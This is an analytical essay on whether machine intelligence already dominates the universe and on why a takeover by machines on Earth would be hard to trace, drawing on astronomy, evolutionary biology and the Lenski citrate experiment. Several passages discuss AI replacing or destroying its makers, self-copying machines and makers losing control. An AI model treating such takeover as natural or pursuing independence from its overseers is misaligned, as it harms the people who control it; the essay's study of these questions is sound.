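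People could prevent a launch more easily than this suggests, at least at first. Launching one probe would take years of the world's electricity, so only a very rich state or company could do it. The equipment would also be hard to hide. Even if an electromagnetic launcher accelerated the probe at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, it would have to be about 60 million kilometres long, slightly more than Mercury's distance from the Sun. Lasers could replace the track, but they would need just as much energy. A government that wanted to prevent launches could watch for construction on that scale, as long as it still controlled the machines it used for monitoring.

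## Whether most intelligence in the universe is already machine

The economic argument for machine expansion does not extend nearly as far as the galaxy, but some astronomers think that machines already make up most of the intelligence in the universe, because civilisations much older than humanity have had time to build them. None of their arguments requires the machines to have started in unwanted jobs, or in paid work at all. The first ones could have been built for research, war or religion. The astronomers' case therefore does not depend on whether economic niches matter on Earth, and even if correct, it would lend almost no support to the economic argument.

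### Five assumptions and a principle

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick, later NASA's chief historian, made the fullest case. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argues that humanity probably lives in a "postbiological universe", one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. He quotes Butler's letter of 1863 and relies partly on Moravec for what will happen on Earth. Encyclopedia's *Postbiological Evolution* (2022) lists five assumptions that it credits to him:

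1. Natural selection produces intelligence beyond Earth.
2. That intelligence is older than human intelligence.
3. Intelligence leads to culture.
4. Culture evolves.
5. Increasing intelligence is a central goal of cultural evolution.

Dick supports the second assumption with the ages of stars. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, and he estimates that the oldest Sun-like stars formed 12.5 billion years ago, when there were already enough heavy elements for rocky planets. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, about as long as it took on Earth, the first civilisations appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. By similar reasoning, the first in this galaxy appeared four to five billion years ago. Other astronomers' estimates run from 1.7 to 8 billion years, so an error of a billion years would hardly affect the argument.

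A civilisation that began so long ago may also have ended long ago. Dick admits that our only evidence of how long technological civilisations last is humanity, which has had radio for little more than a century. But his argument doesn't depend on them lasting billions of years, because he expects a civilisation to become a mixture of biology and machinery between 100 and 1,000 years after it invents electronic computers, and to be postbiological after that.

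Dick bases this expectation on what he calls the Intelligence Principle, that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Human brains have not grown in 100,000 years, and their structure limits what genetic engineering could do, so he expects machines to provide most of the improvement. A society that chose not to improve its intelligence would risk losing to one that did.

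The fifth assumption, which restates this principle, is the weakest. Encyclopedia says that people can already observe it on Earth, but Earth is only one planet, and Dick concedes that nobody has a widely accepted theory of how culture evolves even here. Earth also provides a counterexample. People have known how to breed animals for thousands of years, yet most societies have never tried to breed humans for intelligence, and many people find the idea repugnant. Breeding takes generations to produce results, so a society that refused had little to fear from its rivals. Better AI can give a society an advantage within months, which makes it much harder to refuse.

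The Intelligence Principle therefore seems to depend on competition, and a civilisation with a single government might be able to stop. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, accepts the principle but adds that nobody can predict whether an alien culture would reject the postbiological stage for religious or philosophical reasons. A civilisation might also build extremely intelligent machines and keep them as tools. Machines would replace their makers only if the makers also lost control of them, and the principle does not explain why that would happen.

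Dick (2008) names several of these assumptions himself in *Don't expect ET to be like us*, along with the assumption that machines can match human intelligence, which looks much safer now than it did then. He suspected that the main weakness of his idea was that it might not be bold enough, since people at the start of the computer age would naturally imagine advanced minds as computers. This worry is fair, but it leaves little to test.

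### Rees's arithmetic

The British cosmologist Martin Rees reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015). He writes that human technological civilisation is only centuries old, and that machines may overtake people within another century or two and could then keep evolving for billions of years. So anyone who detected aliens would be unlikely to catch them in the "brief sliver of time" before machines took over.

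As a formula, the chance that a civilisation met at random is machine is

f × M / (f × M + B)

where f is the share of civilisations in which machines take over, M is how long the machines then last, and B is the average time that a civilisation spends in biological form. If machines always take over after 10,000 years and last for a billion, the chance is 99.999%. Dick gets a similar result from slightly different numbers and concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological.

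The answer can change a lot under other assumptions. In this table, every civilisation that machines take over is biological for its first 10,000 years.

| Civilisations taken over by machines | How long the machines last | How long the other civilisations last | Chance of meeting machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 billion years | There are none | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion years | 10,000 years | 99% |
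| All | 1,000 years | There are none | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 billion years | 1 billion years | 10% |

Machines could make up most of the intelligence in the universe without taking over very often, provided that they last and biological civilisations are short-lived. If some biological civilisations also last for a billion years, machines have to take over in most long-lasting civilisations to be the majority. Rees gives good reasons why machines might last, since they need no planet or atmosphere, but he says less about why a civilisation that kept its machines under control should disappear. The ages of stars matter too, because no machine civilisation can have lasted longer than the time since the first one began.

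### A simulation of galaxies

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that astronomers could detect:

N = R × f₁ × n × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, and L is how long a civilisation stays detectable. The factors between them are the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per star, and the shares of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. Nobody knows most of these values even roughly.

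In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) drew random values for the factors in the Drake equation at least 100,000 times per run. For each draw, he calculated N once for biological intelligence and once for machines.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed each year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star | 0.1 to 1 |
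| Share of these that develop life | Almost 0 to 1, with a median of about 0.13 |
| Share of living planets that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Share of intelligent species that build detectable AI | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Years for which either kind stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

For most of these quantities, each tenfold step within the range was equally likely, so a value between 0.001 and 0.01 came up as often as one between 0.1 and 1. In the base case, the median lifetime was 1,000 years for biological civilisations and a million years for machines. De Visscher also tried giving biological civilisations the same lifetimes as machines, and giving machines a median lifetime of 100 million years.

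| Scenario | Galaxies with machines | Galaxies with only biological intelligence | Galaxies with neither | Universes with machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% | 99.5% |
| Longer-lived biology | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% | 99.5% |
| Longer-lived machines | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% | 99.97% |

De Visscher describes the first and last columns of results as spaces that AI dominates. In the base case, these columns make up slightly under half of all galaxies, but about three quarters of those with any intelligence.

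The result depends heavily on how De Visscher defined dominance. A galaxy counted as dominated by AI if it had even one machine civilisation, however many biological ones it also had. The universe counted as dominated if there was one machine civilisation among ten billion galaxies. In the second scenario, biological civilisations outnumbered machine ones by roughly 100 to 1, yet 48% of galaxies still counted as dominated by AI.

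Under the opposite rule, in which biology wins wherever it exists, biology would dominate nearly all the base-case universes, because more than 99% of them also contained biological intelligence. Machines would keep fewer than one in five galaxies. De Visscher defends his rule by arguing that AI would spread much faster than its makers, jumping thousands of light years to set up backups and filling in the gaps later. His argument is plausible, but it assumes much of what the simulation is supposed to show.

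The result also depends on the ranges. De Visscher assumed that building AI is as hard a step as becoming detectable, and had no data on how long machines last. He also used a narrower range for the origin of life than an earlier simulation by Anders Sandberg and colleagues, which had allowed life to be so rare that there might be none elsewhere in the observable universe. When De Visscher made life much rarer, about 95% of galaxies and 70% of universes were empty. Machines still came out ahead in the rest, but by the same rule. His simulation does show that the two kinds of intelligence can be compared despite great uncertainty about the Drake equation, since most of the uncertain factors are common to both.

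### Where everybody is

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?" A civilisation could cross the galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed, so if civilisations are common, some should have arrived or left visible traces long ago. The absence of any known visitors or traces is called the Fermi paradox. Long-lived machines make it harder to explain, because they would have had more time to travel and would find it easier than biological beings.

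Any civilisation that uses energy has to give off heat, so large-scale engineering should be visible from a great distance. A swarm of solar collectors around a star, called a Dyson sphere, would glow in infrared light. In 2015 the astronomer Roger Griffith and colleagues reported on about 100,000 galaxies observed by NASA's infrared telescope WISE. None of them seemed to be turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight would probably have escaped notice, so the search rules out only those that use far more. In the same year, some people hoped that a star's irregular flickering was caused by alien structures, but later observations suggested it was dust.

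In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio reply that machines need not expand. They think natural selection makes living things aggressive but will not govern the evolution of machines, which might lead "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years. But as NASA's lunar factory team warned, natural selection would favour any machines that copied themselves, and one machine in a thousand could be enough to start the process.

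De Visscher tries to avoid this difficulty by assuming that AIs which meet will merge, leaving no rogues. The merged network would see people as neither a threat nor a resource, and would waste no energy on signals that others could detect. But even at the speed of light, a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so distant parts of the network could change a great deal before the rest found out.

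The absence of visible engineering is mainly evidence against Dick's first assumption, that other civilisations exist. It is much weaker evidence about whether civilisations turn into machines. If humanity is alone, most intelligence in the universe is still biological, or was until recently, and the question is only about Earth.

### Civilisations that expand too fast to see

Hanson, who developed the economics of brain emulations, has an explanation that allows for both an empty sky and a crowded universe. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from a puzzle about timing. Suppose that simple matter has to pass through n very unlikely steps to become an advanced civilisation. The chance of completing them all within a time T is then proportional to

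Tⁿ

If producing a civilisation takes six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one. Small, dim stars can last for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear around them in the distant future, and humanity seems to have arrived very early.

Hanson and colleagues explain this with "loud" aliens, who expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they take over. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can evolve in an untouched region. Any civilisation that sees no loud aliens must therefore have appeared before then, as humanity did.

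Their model has three parameters. They base the number of hard steps on the timing of events in Earth's history and take six as a cautious middle value from a range of 3 to 12. They estimate how often loud civilisations appear by treating humanity's date as typical of when such civilisations begin. They infer how fast these civilisations expand from the fact that astronomers have not seen any.

An example makes that last inference clearer. If a civilisation a billion light years away started expanding at half the speed of light, people on Earth would see it coming for a billion years before it arrived, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At 90% of the speed of light, they would have only about 110 million years' warning. So if loud aliens were slow, somebody looking at the sky at a random time would probably see several, but if they are fast, they have already taken over most places from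 which anyone could see them.

With these parameters, loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe by volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity or its descendants could meet one 200 million to two billion years from now. Almost any civilisation that expands this quickly is probably made up of machines, because sending living passengers would take much more fuel, though Hanson and colleagues' model does not require this. If the model is right, machines may already hold nearly half of the universe without having come near our galaxy.

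The model also implies that quiet civilisations are rare unless very few of them become loud. If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones that last a million years, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations can become loud for astronomers to expect that even one other has ever existed in this galaxy, and fewer than about one in ten million for one to be active now. If the galaxy had many quiet civilisations, humanity would therefore have very little chance of expanding.

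These conclusions rest on little evidence, since we know of only one inhabited planet and have seen no sign of other civilisations. The puzzle about timing is largest if planets around small, dim stars can support advanced life. De Visscher cites research by Manasvi Lingam and Abraham Loeb suggesting that stellar winds strip the air from many of these planets. Hanson and colleagues point out that ocean worlds could avoid most such problems, but Lingam and Loeb think technological civilisations are unlikely to develop under water. Hanson and colleagues calculate that even if dim stars cannot support life, humanity still looks early unless there were also very few hard steps.

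### AI as the thing that ends civilisations

In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett suggested almost the reverse, that civilisations develop advanced AI before they have settled securely on more than one planet, and that it destroys them, typically within 200 years of their becoming technological. AI would then be a Great Filter, a step that hardly any civilisation gets past.

If an AI killed its makers and survived, however, it would be a machine civilisation, and we would still have to explain why we don't see it. The proposal works better if AI becomes dangerous before it can survive without people. It might start a war that destroyed the power stations and chip plants it depended on, or it might win, like Čapek's robots, but be unable to make more of itself.

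The filter would also have to destroy nearly every civilisation. If 1,000 civilisations had each reached this stage and each had a 99% chance of destroying itself, about ten would survive on average, and the chance of no survivors would be about one in 23,000. Garrett's proposal can explain why civilisations are rare, but explaining an empty galaxy probably requires another filter too, such as the difficulty of producing life or intelligence.

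In 2025 the astrophysicist Robin Corbet suggested a more mundane explanation, that technology levels off not far above what humans have now. Civilisations would then never build anything large enough to see from afar, and might lose interest in exploring. This does not fully contradict Dick, because his principle applies only as far as intelligence can be improved. The past year of AI progress gives no sign that this limit is near.

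*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes a proposal Sergey Popov made earlier that year. Popov thinks civilisations will leave their largest decisions to AI, which will see no point in expanding through the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev answers that a rational AI would still want to spread its risks, preserve knowledge and study other worlds, and could do so with few resources by using small probes that nobody would notice from a distance.

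On this view, the important threshold is building an industry in space that can maintain and extend itself with little help from living beings. Ivliev argues that a civilisation past that threshold could reach the whole galaxy in about ten million years, even at 1% of the speed of light, and should have left something in or near the Solar System. Since nobody has found anything, he concludes that probably no old, stable civilisation within reach has ever crossed it. If so, independence and expansion are the steps that other civilisations fail to take, and machines do not dominate this part of the universe.

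The weak point in Ivliev's argument is that it treats our not having found machines as evidence that there are none. Astronomers would have noticed a Dyson sphere around a nearby star, but they could easily have missed a 10-kilogram probe on an asteroid. Miletić points out that people have only recently begun to explore the Solar System and cannot treat the absence of probes as a fact. If Ivliev assumes quieter machines, not having found them becomes weaker evidence that they are absent.

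### Why anyone is biological

If machine observers outnumber biological ones by a million to one, it is surprising that the people asking about them are biological. This puzzle relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers.

Suppose two universes seem equally likely at first, one with a million machine observers for each biological one and the other with no machine observers. Every observer in the second universe is biological, compared with only about one in a million in the first. Someone who finds that she is biological should then favour the universe without machine observers by about a million to one.

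One reply is that machines may not count as observers. Rees and Livio leave open whether machines would be conscious or would be philosophical zombies, which behave intelligently but have no inner life. If they are zombies, it would not be surprising that we find ourselves biological, even if machines occupied every galaxy. Rees and Livio think such a future would be rather bleak.

Machine civilisations may also contain far fewer minds than one might expect. Rees points out in Nautilus that an alien intelligence might be a single integrated mind rather than a society, and De Visscher expects AIs to merge whenever they meet. One mind the size of a solar system could do most of the thinking in a galaxy and still count as one observer. The size of the puzzle therefore depends on whether we count minds, thoughts or years of experience, and it is unclear which we should use.

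Other philosophers object to the choice of observers with whom people are compared. People already know that they are biological and live on a young technological planet, so perhaps they should compare themselves only with observers in the same position. Those observers are all biological, so the puzzle disappears. But a narrow enough comparison class can remove any surprise, including surprises that ought to change people's minds.

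A more systematic reply uses a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, under which a person's existence is evidence for theories with more observers. The crowded universe has about a million times as many observers, so the rule raises its odds by a factor of about a million. Finding oneself biological is a million times less likely there, so the two effects cancel. However, the rule would also require people to believe almost any theory with enough observers before making any astronomical observations.

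Whichever reply is right, it also affects Hanson's model, which treats humanity's date as a random draw from the dates when loud civilisations begin. Anyone who uses that reasoning to conclude that the universe is filling with machines has to explain why similar reasoning does not count against there being so many of them.

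## Why the origin of such a change is hard to trace

Astronomers can argue that machines fill the universe without knowing how any of them started. On Earth the origin matters more, because people who want to prevent or steer the change need to know where to act. If machines did become dominant here, a historian might try to work out which economic niche the change began in. The Erewhonians argued about a similar question for years and settled on an arbitrary limit of 271 years. Cases from biology suggest that the historian would have similar trouble, even with far better records.

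### Mistaking a new individual for a tool

In biology, a transition in individuality happens when things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a whole that reproduces as one. Animals descend from single cells that joined up this way, and their cells descend from a merger of two microbes. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks what would happen if a lineage made the new part itself. He argues that people could easily overlook such a transition because they would mistake the new part for a product or a tool.

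Most parts that a lineage makes never become independent of it. An accidentally duplicated gene may take on a new function, but it still reproduces only when the cell does. Language and stone tools changed how people lived but still depended on people. Rainey's clearest exception is transmissible cancer, in which tumour cells pass from one animal to another and outlive the animal they came from. Such cancers occur in Tasmanian devils, shellfish and dogs.

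The dog cancer spreads mainly through mating. Researchers first transplanted it between dogs in 1876, according to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*, but they were unsure at first what caused it. A virus might have been turning each dog's own cells cancerous. Researchers eventually found that all the tumours had the same stray piece of DNA in front of the same gene, and further tests confirmed that they descend from the cells of a single dog. That dog lived about 11,000 years ago according to *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*, or 4,000 to 8,500 years ago according to *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*.

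Biologists could trace this cancer because its cells still carry the evidence. It is much less clear what made that tumour different from the countless others that died with their hosts. Anyone who examined the first dog would probably have seen nothing unusual.

Something a lineage has made can also become an essential part of a new whole. In experiments with bacteria, mutants that exploited a simple group of cells came to seed new groups. Rainey describes three ways people and AI might join similarly. All three could look quite ordinary to the people living through them.

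| Route | What happens | How it might look at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting systems | AI systems that do not reproduce influence which people do well and have children | An app that everybody uses |
| Copying systems | AI systems reproduce and evolve, then form partnerships with people | Software that installs itself |
| Inherited systems | Parents pass AI systems on to their children, so that person and AI reproduce together | A family account |

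Lasting systems would affect human evolution without producing a new individual, because the person and the machine would not reproduce as a pair. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description. He sees inherited systems as the clearest candidate for a transition, and notes that parents already hand down phones and set up their children's accounts with their own data.

He also suggests that firms could begin to reproduce. Firms compete but do not normally have offspring. If an AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, its owner could copy the system to another city and hire new staff there. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the firms that produced the most faithful copies. These firms would tend to keep employees who followed the system's instructions. A fast-food chain already does some of this with a handbook,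 so the change might not begin on any particular day.

Complex cells arose when two microbes merged. The descendants of one became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and those of the other became mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, and that having made the AI would not protect them. He describes what could happen but says little about how likely it is.

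Signs of such a merger are hard to interpret. According to *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025), Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg have noticed that AI systems influence people's careers and choice of partner, and that people increasingly rely on them for memory and decisions. But dating agencies and address books did similar things, so a historian would find the same signs around many tools that never merged with their users.

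### Early stages that leave no trace

In 1966 Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, proposed that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals. Georgia Tech's *Clays and the Origin of Life* explains that clay grows in layers, and that defects and patterns of electric charge in one layer can carry over to the next. A crystal can therefore copy a pattern, and some patterns will spread better than others. *Life's Crystal Code* describes one of his favourite candidates for these first crystals, a mineral that forms shapes like Brussels sprouts inside sandstone without blocking water flow.

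On this theory, organic molecules first helped the crystals to copy themselves. Later the molecules could reproduce on their own and no longer needed the clay. Cairns-Smith called this a genetic takeover. In *Seven clues to the origin of life*, he compares it to building a stone arch, which falls if any stone is missing. Builders hold the stones up with scaffolding until the arch is complete, then take the scaffolding away. Someone who had never seen scaffolding might conclude that nobody could build an arch one stone at a time.

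Some scientists discount the idea that life began as clay crystals, because living things show no sign of a mineral origin, but a complete takeover by organic molecules would leave no sign. That answers the objection, though it also makes the theory very hard to test. Scientists had run only a handful of experiments on it in its first 50 years, according to svobodennarod.eu's *The idea that life began as clay crystals is 50 years old*. Frozen Evolution's *Organisms may have originally been based on an entirely different principle* objects that it is hard to imagine how information could move from defects in clay to sequences in DNA. It may not have had to move, since the molecules could have built up their own information while the clay still did most of the copying. The theory has never been widely accepted, but even if it is false, it shows why a complete takeover would be hard to trace.

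Bacteria provide a more familiar example of lost scaffolding. In his 2023 paper, Rainey imagines a pond where cells need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. A mat of cells grows around each reed until it becomes too heavy and sinks, and cells from another mat then settle on the empty reed. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so the mats compete and leave offspring even though the cells have not evolved a way to reproduce as a group. If they later evolved one, they could live without reeds, and a biologist who found them in open water would have no reason to think of reeds. A law or an employer's rule that made people carry an AI device could play the same role as the reeds. Once people could not cope without the device, they would keep carrying it even if the rule lapsed.

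Moravec applied the idea of genetic takeover to machines in a 1987 talk and then in a chapter called *Human Culture*. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he argues that human culture used to depend on people's brains but now also relies on libraries and computers, and that machines do more each year to maintain it. When machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, he writes, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". People would then have the role that clay had in the original idea of genetic takeover.

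Machines would leave a much better record than crystals did, at least at first. Patents and invoices survive, and the first Unimate is in a museum. Old designs can also persist inside new ones, as the 1870s keyboard layout does on today's phones. But people keep these old designs because they are hard to change, and machines that could easily redesign everything they used might remove them all. Even with a complete archive, it would be harder to establish which machines mattered than which came first.

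### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

An experiment with bacteria shows how long an important change can occur before a visible one. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. Every day, someone in his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations the team freezes a sample. The bacteria survive freezing, so the team can restart a population from any of these samples. The bacteria live on a little glucose. The liquid also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot absorb when oxygen is present.

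In January 2003, a researcher noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). Cloudiness had always meant contamination before, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. When it turned cloudy again in April, tests showed that the bacteria were eating citrate. This was the most dramatic change in the experiment, and the laboratory had discarded it in January as contamination.

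The frozen samples contained citrate eaters as early as generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5% of the population. Their share rose to 19% and then fell to about 1%. Further mutations then let them use citrate efficiently and take over.

Blount wanted to know whether the bacteria had needed only one extremely rare mutation to eat citrate, which could have happened at any time, or whether earlier mutations had made that ability more likely to evolve. He and his colleagues therefore restarted the experiment from bacteria frozen at different generations. If a single rare mutation was enough, citrate eaters should have appeared equally often from every starting point.

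| Type of replay | Started before generation 20,000 | Citrate eaters | Started at generation 20,000 or later | Citrate eaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations grown for about 3,700 generations | 12 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Dishes of citrate watched for 59 days | 40 | 0 | 300 | 5 |
| A larger set of dishes watched for 45 days | 800 | 0 | 2,000 | 8 |

All 17 successful replays started from generation 20,000 or later, and most started from after generation 30,000. If the starting generation made no difference, a pattern this strong would occur less than once in 10,000 attempts. At least one mutation that mattered had therefore spread by generation 20,000, about five years before the first known citrate eaters. Nobody could have noticed it then, because its only known effect was to make a later mutation more likely. Even with it, fewer than one replay in a hundred succeeded.

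In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) later gave the original ancestor a copy of the mutation that first let the bacteria absorb citrate. It seemed to improve fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest difference they could measure. The same mutation harmed 11 of 23 strains from later in the experiment. They think that better ways of using glucose outcompeted it at first, and that many strains then evolved in ways that made it harmful. It could succeed only after other mutations had removed that harm and the bacteria's general rate of improvement had slowed. Part of the cause was therefore a drop in the frequency of competing improvements, which a list of inventions would leave out.

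Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no other flask has produced citrate eaters in 20 more years. But they doubt that the trait requires an unusual history, because their own team obtained citrate eaters much faster by selecting for them directly. Both sides could be right, since earlier mutations mattered in Lenski's flasks, where the bacteria had glucose to compete for, and may matter less where bacteria must use citrate or starve. Similarly, a niche that was essential in one economy might be unnecessary in another.

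The causes also go back further than the bacteria. Bernard Davis, a microbiologist, added citrate to his recipe for the liquid in the late 1940s because it helped penicillin kill bacteria. Other laboratories copied the recipe without reducing the amount, although *E. coli* needs only a trace. The origin of the citrate eaters could reasonably be the recipe, the unknown early mutation or the change that let them absorb citrate. AI has a similar prehistory, because companies developed graphics chips largely for video games before anyone used them to train language models.

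### When several starts would each be enough

Suppose that ten niches each have a 30% chance of leading to machine dominance, and that what happens in one does not affect the others. The chance that at least one of them leads there is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

| Niches left open | Chance of dominance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 30% |

Closing one niche in advance would lower the chance by only about one percentage point. A government would have to close nine of the ten to bring the chance below 50%.

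There is also an 85% chance that two or more of the niches would each have been enough. The historian could still find out which one led to the change first. But lawyers often test whether an act caused harm by asking if the harm would have happened without it, and by that test none of these niches would count as a cause. The economic historian Robert Fogel reached a similar conclusion about railways, which many people had thought indispensable to America's growth. In a book that Blount cites as an early serious use of imagined history, Fogel worked out what would have happened if the country had extended its canals instead, and concluded that the economy of 1890 would have been only slightly smaller.

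The calculation assumes that the niches are independent, but they probably are not, since they may all need the same chips and the same general software. Suppose there is a 50% chance that cheap general AI arrives, and that each niche has a 60% chance of leading to dominance if it does and none if it doesn't. Each niche still has a 30% chance overall, but the total falls from 97% to 50%. Closing one niche then barely changes the total, while halving the chance that cheap general AI arrives halves it.

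The result also depends on the ten chances being equal. If one niche had a 90% chance and the other nine had 1% each, closing the big one would reduce the chance of entry through at least one niche from 91% to 9%. The automation of AI research might be a niche like that, since better AI would speed up entry into all the others. A single niche can therefore matter, but a historian or a government would need to know the chances before picking one.

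### Forgetting the niches that led nowhere

People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was easier to predict than it was, which is called hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups different endings and told others none. Those told an ending generally rated it as more likely than those told none did.

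A historian trying to explain how machines became dominant would work backward from the outcome. The niches that led to it would be famous, while those that led nowhere would be hard to find. Suppose that machines had entered 100 niches, 60 of them in dangerous work, and that three of the 100 eventually led to dominance, including two of the dangerous ones. Dangerous niches would then have been hardly more likely to lead to dominance than the rest, at two in 60 (3.3%) compared with one in 40 (2.5%). But a historian who knew only about the three successes would see that two of them were dangerous, and might conclude that such changes tend to begin in dangerous work. To avoid this mistake, the historian would need a list of all 100 niches, including those that led nowhere.

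The same bias affects people who argue about the future. A story that begins with a robot in a foundry is easy to tell because industrial robots spread, but few people tell one that begins with a bomb-disposal robot.

### Finding causes by comparison

Historians and biologists often identify causes by comparing cases. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould suggested replaying the history of life to see whether it would come out the same, but regretted that nobody could. Biologists now do this on a small scale, as *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes. They test whether identical populations evolve alike, or put populations with different histories into the same conditions. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) used a replay to investigate why bacteria that could not eat citrate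 died out after living for more than 10,000 generations beside bacteria that could.

Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks, and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, does it with its teeth and a long finger. The opportunity seems to have mattered more than the animals' ancestry, though ancestry determined how each one reaches the grubs. Blount and colleagues conclude that closely related populations often evolve in similar ways, and that different outcomes become more likely as their histories diverge.

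Economists can make similar comparisons between countries and industries, as they have done to measure the effects of robots on jobs and injuries. If Argentina allowed companies run by AI agents and its neighbours did not, researchers could see where agents took on more kinds of work. The comparison would be imperfect because an Argentine agent could sell its services in Chile, whereas bacteria never move between Lenski's flasks. It would still be much better evidence than a story about how one machine led to another.

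AI developers can get closer to Lenski's method. They can save a model at many points during training, much as he freezes bacteria, and restart training from each point without some of the data. This might show that an ability that appeared suddenly depended on something the model learned much earlier. These experiments would not explain why firms bought the model or why a government came to rely on it.

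These methods work best on steps that happen many times, such as a machine's entry into a niche or its move from one job to another, but worldwide dominance would happen once. To have a good chance of detecting the effect of closing one of the ten independent niches, someone would need to compare about 3,500 worlds where all ten were open with about 3,500 where one was closed.

### Deciding where to intervene

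A government that waited until it knew which niche was dangerous would probably wait too long. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, wrote that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what it will do, and that by the time they know, it is hard to change. Judging by the citrate experiment, the first visible sign may also look like an ordinary fault.

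Regulating a single niche can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as protecting the people who work in it. As a way to prevent machine dominance, it makes sense mainly if that niche is much more likely than the others to lead to dominance. Otherwise a government would do better to regulate something that all the niches need, or a later step that every route includes. The government could also require developers to keep old models and records of where they were used, so that researchers could make comparisons later.

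Vets have controlled the dog cancer without knowing what made the first tumour contagious. *Canine Transmissible Venereal Tumor* reports that strict control of dog populations has nearly eliminated locally acquired cases in Western Europe, while the disease remains common in most low-income countries, where more dogs roam freely. The equivalent for machines would be limiting how AI systems copy themselves and obtain chips and electricity. Such limits would be harder to justify than controls on stray dogs because they would hinder many harmless uses.
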